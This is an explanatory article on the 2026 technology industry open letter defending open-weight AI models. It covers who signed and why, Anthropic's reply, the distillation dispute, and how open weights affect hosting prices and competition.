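# The 2026 technology industry letter to Washington on open-weight AI models and competition

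## What the letter says and why it was written

On 24 July 2026, 25 technology companies, investors and foundations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter to US policymakers about open-weight AI models. Anyone can download and run these models, whereas closed models stay on a company's own computers and are sold as a service. The signatories, led by Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, argued that open-weight models lower costs, widen competition and improve security. They asked the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and data, and to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed.

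### Open-weight and closed models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure feeds the model enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The finished weights determine how the model responds to any input, and anyone who has them can run the model with the right software and enough computing power. Running a trained model is called inference.

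The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself or shares them only with chosen cloud partners. Customers use the model over the internet, either in an app or through an interface that lets their own software send it requests. They pay by subscription or by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. This arrangement lets the supplier monitor use and enforce its own settings, although it still sees little of what customers finally do with the output, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The supplier can also withdraw the model. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two models by the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market on security grounds, as Forlini reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Both were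 frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable in existence at the time. Most frontier models are closed.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. A customer with suitable hardware can run a copy privately, with no further contact with the developer. For the largest models, getting suitable hardware is an obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the events of July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, far more than a desktop computer can hold in memory. Many users therefore go to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access by the token. When K3's weights came out, seven providers were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the developer's own price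 of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

To a buyer, an open-weight model run by a host can look much like a closed one. But a buyer who wants to leave the host can move the identical model to another host or run it themselves. Buyers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does, and keep the resulting weights. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the customised model.

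A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, as Tse and colleagues stress. Open models can also come with conditions. Anybody can download K3, but its licence requires any company that sells models as a service and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with the developer before using the model commercially.

Open-weight models were already common by 2026. *AI openness*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that they made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models in 2025. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

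### The weeks before the letter

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts in the administration to keep US companies from using Chinese models, after other officials had stopped several such plans. The letter came out at the end of that week. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets it as an attempt to prevent any ban or limit on open-weight models.

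The signatories published their defence of open weights three days before K3's weights became available to download. On 25 July the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown to 27 July. Washington was already debating restrictions on the weights, although nobody outside Moonshot had them yet.

### The comparison with open-source software

The letter has ten paragraphs and roughly a thousand words. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the launch version, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text with a longer list of names. The signatories make their factual claims without citing studies or giving prices, market shares or examples of attacks.

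The letter's signatories begin with the 1980s, when, they write, pioneers of open-source software challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Software from that community now supports most of the internet and runs in the US military and federal agencies, and the country "now faces a similar choice with artificial intelligence". This account compresses the chronology a little. The 1980s movement called itself free software, and developers associated with the Netscape browser and the Linux operating system coined the term "open source" only in the late 1990s, as Young explains in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (2026).

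How similar the choice is depends on what a user receives. Source code is the text of a program, which people write and others can read and change. Weights are the output of a training process. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts language models with the Linux kernel. Developers can study the kernel's human-written source code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from it. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, often in ways its makers can neither predict nor explain, and even they have trouble repeating the process with the same result.

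For that reason, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release, in addition to the weights, the software used to prepare the training data and train the model, all the training data they can legally share, and a detailed description of any they cannot. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute AI2, met it. Llama 2 from Meta, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Mixtral from the French company Mistral did not, and all three companies were among the first to sign the letter.

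The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, describes what users lose when a model's weights are released without its training data. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit content in its training data cannot remove that content and retrain the model. A regulator cannot search the data for instructions relevant to bioweapons. A scientist cannot find out whether the data included the answers to a benchmark, in which case a high score would prove little. Marcus names Nvidia's Nemotron models as an exception among the signatories' products, because Nvidia publishes their training data and recipes along with the weights.

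These objections weaken the comparison on inspection more than on free use and adaptation. A startup can build on a downloaded model much as an earlier one built on Linux. Weights are harder to inspect than code, however, and the signatories rely on inspection later, when they write that open-source software showed transparency to be "more secure than obscurity". Published weights do allow some research that closed models rule out, because certain studies of a model's internal workings require direct access to its parameters, as Tse and colleagues note. But researchers have to experiment on the finished model, which is slower and less conclusive than reading a program. To their credit, the signatories never call the models open source. They use the term "open-weight" and define it, though their definition includes the word "inspect".

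### The case for open weights

The title rests on the letter's second paragraph, in which the signatories argue that American leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by whether an open ecosystem spreads AI into every sector of the economy. By that standard, a cheap and capable model helps American businesses wherever it was made, whereas a strong Chinese release is a loss for the United States if leadership means having the most capable model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, judges leadership by capability. According to a summary of his 27 July reply by PPC Land, a marketing news site, he fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights. Much of the disagreement over the letter is about how to define leadership, which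 data on prices or adoption would not settle.

The next three paragraphs are about economics, starting with access. The signatories say that organisations can build on an advanced open model without training one from scratch or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They want the most capable models reserved for the hardest problems and small, specialised ones used for the rest. They believe AI will stay affordable across billions of everyday tasks only if people use it this way. Part of the saving they describe comes from choosing a smaller model, which customers can also do with closed models, and the letter gives no figures for how much open weights add to the saving.

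The signatories expect open-weight models to make it easier for companies to enter the market, because many organisations can adapt and deploy the same advanced model. They expect this to increase competition among model developers and among the businesses around them, from cloud computing and chips to applications and services. That competition, in their view, should lower costs and keep the gains of AI from collecting "in a few hands". Hosting is the clearest example, because several companies can sell the same model and customers can compare them directly.

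The paragraph on customer control addresses companies' worry that investing in AI will tie them to one supplier, or that they will lose the knowledge they build up while using its product. The signatories argue that open weights let a company control its own data, adapt and evaluate the model itself, run it wherever the business requires, and own any resulting improvements. They connect this to "American sovereignty", which in the letter covers both a firm's independence from its supplier and the country's independence from others. These do not necessarily go together. An American firm that runs a Chinese model on its own servers has gained independence from its supplier, but it is debatable whether the country has gained independence from others.

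The signatories acknowledge that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control them after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Tse and colleagues describe the same risks in similar terms in their framework, written jointly for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. The signatories and the people who study these risks therefore agree about what release entails but disagree about the remedy. The signatories reject prohibition because, they argue, attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks.

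The letter also argues that openness may itself be a route to safety. It says that closed models can suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect, and that a market dependent on a few of them has a few single points of failure. Open models, by contrast, allow a wide community to find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The letter says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to security, but it states without qualification that open models "broaden defensive capability". Amodei objected to this part of the letter in particular. Forlini quotes him as thinking it "at least as likely" that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders.

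Before the formal requests, the security passage ends by calling for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" instead of an assumption that closed systems are safer by default. This standard is in tension with the signatories' concession that nobody can recall a released model, because copies will have spread by the time harm is demonstrated. Tse and colleagues instead conclude from the impossibility of recall that developers should set more conservative triggers in the tests they run before an open release. The signatories could correctly answer that harm from one model can justify rules for the next, but those rules would not address the first model.

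### What the signatories asked for

The last part of the letter turns from claims to requests. The signatories asked policymakers for:

- wider access to computing power for startups and researchers;
- investment in shared training assets, meaning datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- no "premature restrictions" on open models that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas;
- targeted legal and commercial measures against misappropriation of closed models, in place of sweeping limits on common techniques.

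Another sentence, about strong "application layers" (the products that companies build on top of models), is too vague to count as a request. The requests are less concrete than PPC Land said they were. The signatories name no sum of money, agency or bill, and they do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They come closest in the security passage, with its standard of demonstrated harm.

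The first two requests are also less closely tied to open weights than their place in the letter suggests. The letter does not make help conditional on publishing the resulting model, so a startup could use subsidised computing power to train a closed one. Only the request for restraint bore on that week's events. It makes no distinction by country of origin, so it covers Chinese open models as fully as American ones.

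The fourth request concerns distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The signatories describe it as a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models, in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They consider "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern but do not say which efforts are unlawful. Willison thought this was the letter's one surprising passage. Its timing helps explain it, because the administration accused Moonshot that same week of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation. Yet Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) also quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, as writing that "legitimate AI distillation" plays a vital role in open innovation, and that covert distillation on an industrial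 scale is unacceptable. The White House and the signatories thus drew the same general distinction but differed over the response, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions.

### Date, China and the free market

Some later coverage of the letter is misleading. On 4 August, *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, presented it as an appeal for a "free, competitive AI market" that would "counter China". The letter is dated 24 July, and Bolt mentions that the companies had signed it more than a week earlier.

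The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) on the day of publication. Bolt writes of a warning about losing ground to Chinese rivals, but the closest the letter comes to this is a phrase about driving innovation "overseas". The circumstances make his reading understandable, but they also partly contradict it, because the restrictions under discussion in Washington would have applied to Chinese models, which some signatories wanted to keep using. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could put some welcome pressure on prices.

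The signatories praise competition at length, and Bolt is right to give that weight, but the letter does not make a purely free-market case. It asks for restraint, yet two of its four requests call on the government to do more. Government investment in datasets and evaluation tools is public spending, and wider access to computing power would probably need some as well.

### The number of signatures

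Published counts of the signatories vary because the list kept growing while the date at the top stayed the same. Nvidia's launch copy has 25 names. This matches the count in Constantin (2026), *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, which listed those three companies "and 22 others" on 24 July. By about 28 July the number was 77. PPC Land, the source of that figure, wrongly gives it as the count on the day of publication. Willison gave 235 on 2 August, but his count may be slightly older because he first wrote the text for a newsletter. Microsoft reported more than 270 as of 3 August and later posted a notice that it was "no longer adding new signatories". More than nine in ten of the organisations on the final list therefore joined after publication, including OpenAI and Google.

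## Who signed, who did not, and what they stand to gain

Accounts differ on who led the effort. Shepard credits both Nvidia and Microsoft, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Willison writes that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. Nvidia hosted the launch copy, and Huang shared it in his first post on X, which drew 63.2 million views within days, according to PPC Land. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also shared the letter, and Microsoft published the list of signatories as it grew. None of these accounts identifies who wrote the letter.

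### The signatories by type of business

The final list on Microsoft's site has 273 names. Some subsidiaries appear alongside their owners, such as GitHub with Microsoft and Red Hat with IBM. The table sorts the commercial signatories by how they earn money.

| Type of business | Examples from the list | Main income | Likely effect of cheap open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and hardware makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Groq, Dell, Lenovo | Selling chips and servers | More use of AI, so more hardware sales |
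| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Renting out computers, selling inference | More models to sell, with little or nothing owed to a developer |
| Software and application companies | Replit, Notion, Box, Zendesk, Uber | Selling their own products | Lower costs |
| Open-weight developers | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | Hosted access, licences, custom work | Mixed: freedom to publish, but free rivals |
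| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, General Catalyst | Gains on shares in startups | Depends on which startups they own |
| Closed-model developers | OpenAI, Google | Subscriptions and tokens | Pressure on prices |

Several companies belong in more than one row. Google designs AI chips, rents out computers, publishes the open-weight Gemma models and sells its closed Gemini models. Software and application companies make up well over half of the list. Nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI also signed, but sorting by source of income explains little about them.

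Although the letter is about American leadership, several of its signatories are based outside the United States. Mistral of France and Black Forest Labs of Germany signed at launch. SAP and Siemens of Germany, Nokia of Finland, Spotify of Sweden, Cohere of Canada and Sakana AI of Japan joined later, as did Lenovo, a computer maker with head offices in Hong Kong and Beijing. No Chinese developer of leading models has signed.

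The most prominent US technology companies that did not sign are Anthropic, Apple, Oracle and Salesforce. Oracle rents out computing power and Salesforce sells business software, so one would expect both to have signed on commercial grounds alone. The research institute AI2, whose OLMo models meet the Open Source Initiative's strict definition of openness, did not sign either. Signing was voluntary, and not signing does not amount to opposing the letter. Of these organizations, only Anthropic became the subject of a public argument.

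### Why cheap models help companies that sell something else

Two products are complements when people use them together, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheaper flights, for example, lead people to book more hotel rooms. Models and computing power are complements because running a model takes computing power.

Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, of which $4 pays for computing and $6 goes to the developer. Customers buy 100 million tokens a day, so they spend $1,000 a day, and the suppliers of computing receive $400. Then someone releases an equally good open-weight model, and competition between hosts brings the price down to $5, of which $4 still pays for computing and $1 goes to the host. If customers respond by buying 250 million tokens a day, they spend $1,250 a day. The suppliers of computing now receive $1,000 and the hosts $250, while the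 closed developer loses the $600 a day it used to receive.

Suppliers of computing gain even if customers hardly respond to the lower price. At 110 million tokens, total spending falls to $550, but spending on computing still rises to $440. More generally, the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies both the number of tokens sold and the revenue from computing by 2^*e*, so computing revenue rises whenever *e* is above zero. Total spending changes by a factor of 2^(*e*−1) and rises only when *e* is above one. A chip maker can therefore profit from cheap models even while the market's total revenue shrinks.

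The example leaves out what the closed developer did with its $600. If it spent half on chips to train its next model, computing suppliers were receiving $700 a day before the open model arrived, and volume would have to reach 175 million tokens to make up the loss. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made a related point when K3 appeared, arguing that open weights deter capital investment in AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's summary of his thread on X. The example also assumes that both models need equal amounts of computing. If the open model needed half as much, total use would have to double to keep chip sales level.

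Running the most capable version of K3 requires several million dollars' worth of Nvidia processors, according to Semafor, which therefore considered the model good news for Nvidia's shareholders. But Nvidia's share price fell after K3 came out. Investors were apparently more worried about China closing the gap than hopeful about extra chip sales.

Nvidia has other reasons to want open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are among its big customers, but both want to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Forlini suggests that users of open models could in time become Nvidia's main customers. Lü (吕) (2026) reports in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Nvidia announced plans in March 2026 to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Lü sees this as an attempt to make Nvidia's hardware the industry standard. Lü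 also describes Microsoft as OpenAI's largest shareholder and interprets its signature as a hedge, since Microsoft's cloud business can earn money from open models if OpenAI's position weakens. Meta earns its money from advertising and has given away its Llama models for years, which puts pressure on the prices of closed rivals.

Baseten and Fireworks, two signatories that host AI models, were already gaining from low-cost Chinese models, according to *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026). A ban would stop both companies from offering those models.

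### Application companies, investors and open-weight developers

A company that builds a product on top of a model buys the model as an input, so it gains by paying less for it. Inference costs leave many AI startups with only 45 cents of each dollar of revenue for engineering and sales, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay by Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm that is not on the list. A startup that spent 20 cents of each dollar on serving customers would have 80 cents left. The essay doesn't mention that rivals can download the same cheap model, so competition may force a startup to pass much of the saving on to its customers. Even so, no startup wants to lose a supplier that its competitors abroad can keep. That same week, more than 200 startups and investors, including leaders from Replit and Y Combinator, were forming a "Little Tech Alliance",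 whose first act was to write to the administration against a ban on Chinese models.

Whether investors gain from open models depends on what they own. *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (Axios, 2026) cites figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to US startups in the first half of 2026. Cheap open models threaten the returns on that money but help investors whose startups buy AI. Parker Conrad, chief executive of the software company Rippling, accused "politically-connected growth investors" of mobilising to protect their stakes in Anthropic.

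Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter on the first day, but it had made its case well before K3. In April, *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) set out the firm's proposals, including a public institute to give startups and researchers affordable computing power, data and evaluation tools. The letter's first two requests closely resemble these proposals, so they look more like part of a lobbying agenda the firm was already pursuing openly than a reaction to the events of July.

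American open-weight developers fit the theory of complements least well. For Reflection or Arcee AI, the model is the product, and a better, free Chinese model is a direct competitor. A ban limited to Chinese models would help them sell their own, yet they signed the letter at launch. They may have feared that rules written for Chinese models would spread to all open weights. Foundation Capital argues that as long as officials consider bans, every American open-model project risks losing its market before the model is ready. The companies may also believe in openness, or they may build on Chinese models themselves and would lose more from a ban than they gained.

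### The late signatures of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, so they would earn less if prices fell as the signatories promise. Neither company signed at launch, but both had signed by the end of the weekend.

Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) said the two companies were jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that open source was part of "democratizing access" but should come within a national framework, which the company had not spelled out. The spokesperson added that Chinese advances in open-weight models were "not an argument against openness". On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", but according to Forlini he avoided directly saying he opposed a ban. The next day the chief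 executive, Sam Altman, welcomed Huang's post and said he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, according to Yang's (杨) *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's name then appeared on the list with little publicity.

Foundation Capital doubts that OpenAI's endorsement of the letter was sincere. Its essay cites reports that OpenAI had lobbied alongside Anthropic against Chinese open models, and says that endorsing the letter in public while working against it in private "costs OpenAI very little". Forlini suggests that OpenAI may instead have endorsed the letter because it fears a government that decides which models companies can sell. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after Washington forced Anthropic's models off the market, and Brockman said the company had worked "very closely with the government" before the release.

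The letter is also easy for a closed developer to sign. It does not require anyone to publish weights, and it supports legal measures against unlawful copying from closed models, which OpenAI had been asking for. OpenAI also has open-weight models of its own. Signing on these terms is consistent with both sincere support and a wish to avoid criticism. OpenAI's requests to officials once a specific restriction is proposed would be better evidence of its motives.

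Google has said less. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) had no comment from the company on why it was missing from the letter when the article was published, and noted that Google regularly releases open models. Google's other businesses make the signature less surprising, since it can rent out computers to people who run anyone's model. Outsiders cannot tell whether that would outweigh a loss of revenue from Gemini.

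Amazon was in a similar position. It is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), yet it signed within days of publication. It also runs a very large cloud business that hosts open models. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed the same weekend as OpenAI and Google, after Musk endorsed the letter on X.

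### Anthropic and the accusation of protectionism

By Monday 27 July Anthropic was the only leading US developer that had not signed. On 19 July, before the letter came out, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". He meant OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks has long warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. After the letter came out, he wrote that Anthropic would not stop "until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark also thought Anthropic had commercial reasons for its reluctance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

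No one disputes that the closed labs would gain from a ban, but there is less evidence that they sought one. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the labs, and the mention of allies makes the claim hard to check against any one company's denial.

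The other piece of evidence was a remark by Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI. In his thread about K3, he wrote that the government did not need to ban Chinese models because it could direct "every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD", meaning non-binding guidance that spreads fear, uncertainty and doubt, until regulated companies chose to stop using the models. Sacks called the deliberate use of regulatory uncertainty "completely unacceptable".

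Reports disagree about whether Ball was recommending this. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says he argued for the policy and retracted the claim after criticism. The AI Daily Brief describes the remark as a guess about what the administration would eventually do. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that he expected the administration to settle on the policy as "their best strategy", and that he later denied endorsing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". His critics understandably took a prediction about the administration's "best strategy" as advice. But the remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI was lobbying for and no evidence about Anthropic.

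Dario Amodei replied to the accusation in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weights models would not stop hostile governments from building powerful AI, nor would it stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He conceded that a ban would shield American developers from rivals, but denied that this had ever been his aim.

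Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right answer to concerns about distillation. He disagreed with its claims about security, and asked for three measures in place of a ban:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling. China makes few advanced chips itself, and more capable models generally take more computing power to train, so he expects such controls to keep Chinese models behind American ones.
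- The government should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, should have to pass safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Foundation Capital considers these requests "something close" to a ban. That is an overstatement for most open-weight models, which would be exempt, but it is more plausible for frontier models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that Anthropic proposed in June that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Amodei writes that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, so a test that required durable guardrails could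 block most open-weight frontier releases even if it did not mention open weights. All three measures would also hamper Moonshot, a direct competitor that the White House accuses of copying Anthropic's work. One would expect such measures from a company worried about national security, its prices, or both.

The Next Web found a further tension in Anthropic's record. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It objected that other models already offered the same capability, and defenders of open weights make much the same objection to a ban on Chinese models. The article also gives the best answer to the charge of inconsistency. Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controls, which is different from publishing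 one that nobody can withdraw.

A claim can be true even if the person or company making it stands to gain from it. Nvidia would sell more chips if open weights spread, but open weights may still lower prices for everyone. Anthropic would have fewer competitors if open frontier models disappeared, yet the signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights. A motive is a reason to ask for evidence and to give unsupported claims little weight. That applies to the letter, whose signatories cite no studies, and equally to Sacks, who invests in AI. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. One example is Amodei's rejection of a ban that would have protected his company, though he gave up little by rejecting it when most of the industry was attacking him for supposedly wanting one.

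The quarrel continued after Amodei's statement. In August Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Those who split over the letter still agreed on some questions about AI risk. On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

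## How open weights affect prices and competition

The signatories' central economic claim is that open weights create rivalry, which "drives down costs". *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance was still making this case in December. The claim depends on two effects. Many hosts can sell the same published model, so none can charge much above its own costs. Closed developers then face a cheap substitute and have to cut their prices or offer something better. There is good evidence that hosts compete, but the pressure on closed developers is harder to establish and smaller than a comparison of token prices suggests.

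### Competition between hosts

In 2025, only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5, then a leading closed model, while 16 hosts sold the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 (Nagle and Yue, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, 2025).

Kimi K3 attracted hosts just as quickly. The number of hosts rose from seven in late July to 20 by late November. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page then listed 29 offers, because some hosts sell a faster version at a higher price. Ten of the offers still matched Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The most popular offer, with 15.7% of K3's tokens, was priced at $0.276 for input and $9.60 for output, which is 36% less than Moonshot's output price.

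Customers can pay different average prices to hosts with the same list prices. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and each request repeats most of the text from earlier steps. A host can store its processing of that text in a cache and charge less for reusing it. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input instead of $3. Two hosts with these same list prices cost customers an average of $0.51 and $1.55 per million input tokens, because the first found 92% of the input in its cache and the second only 54%. Part of that gap may come from differences in how their customers used the model.

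Hosts could also save money by running a model in ways that make it less accurate, which would make a low price misleading. The testing company Artificial Analysis checks for this. In its *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, accuracy at 11 hosts ranged from 95% to 101% of a reference copy's, so most K3 buyers face little risk of getting a much less accurate model.

Prices have not fallen to the cost of the hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs Kimi K3 on different chips and divides each chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. In August, its *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* put the cost at $0.08 to $0.12 per million tokens on four Nvidia systems, for coding work at 50 tokens per second per user. In November, no provider on OpenRouter charged less than $0.12 per million tokens for K3, even for cached input, the cheapest kind of token.

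That does not prove that hosts make large profits, because the benchmark assumes busy chips and the low hardware costs of a very large cloud company, and leaves out staff costs and any payment to Moonshot. Speed also costs money, because a chip that answers each user faster can serve fewer users at once. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs B300 Performance per Dollar*, the cost on Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $0.08 to $0.27 per million tokens as speed rose from 53 to 142 tokens per second.

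### Why the developer recovers little of its training cost

Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays before it publishes a model. Other companies that host the model did not pay that cost, so they can profit at any price above their own running costs. If the developer raises its price to recover the cost of training, customers can buy access to the same model from another host. The more competition between hosts lowers prices, the less the developer earns from each token.

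In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated how developers weigh this trade-off. They used data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a mathematical model in which developers choose how open to be and other companies choose what to build on. They found that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on later gains. Moonshot's history fits this. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, according to Interconnected's *Kimi’s tightrope*, and the open models that followed made the company known abroad. Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve everyone itself, and had to pause new sign-ups when it launched K3.

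With K3, Moonshot tried to recover more through its licence, which requires larger hosts to sign separate agreements. It was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage in August. By late October, Amazon was among the hosts that Artificial Analysis tested.

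A host that owes the developer a share of its revenue must charge more to break even. If serving a million tokens costs the host *c* and the developer's share is *r*, the host must charge at least *c*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 30%, that minimum is 43% higher than without the payment. These payments could fund the next Kimi model, but they also reduce the saving the signatories promise. Companies that run K3 only for internal use owe nothing.

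Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* suggests that open models would not naturally produce such similar prices from so many hosts, though it found no proof that Moonshot sets them. Prices for the earlier Kimi K2.6 give a reason to doubt that suggestion. Its licence did not require hosts to make a deal, yet eight of the 22 hosts compared in *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, by the price tracker Token Monopoly, charged exactly $263 for the same monthly workload. Moonshot was one of the eight. The other hosts charged between $204 and $315. Hosts may simply copy the developer's price until a rival gives them a reason to charge less.

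### Price per token and price per task

Nagle and Yue found that, weighted by usage, open models cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Their data cover May to September 2025, when open models were much cheaper than K3 is now. K3's output costs $15 per million tokens, compared with $4 for K2.6.

Customers pay for finished work, however, and models differ in how many tokens they need to do it. Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore also reports the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index, which combined nine tests when K3 came out. The table shows the July 2026 results. The figure for Fable 5 comes from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a DeepLearning.AI article that cites the same index.

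| Model | Weights | Score compared with K3 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Lower (44 against 57) | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Lower (51 against 57) | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Higher | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Similar | $1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | Higher | $2.75 |

K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8, a closed model of similar ability, but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model that scored higher. A customer could get most of the saving by switching from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so competition between closed developers may restrain prices as much as open weights do. The savings are far larger for work that a weaker model can handle, which supports the signatories' advice to reserve the most capable models for the hardest problems.

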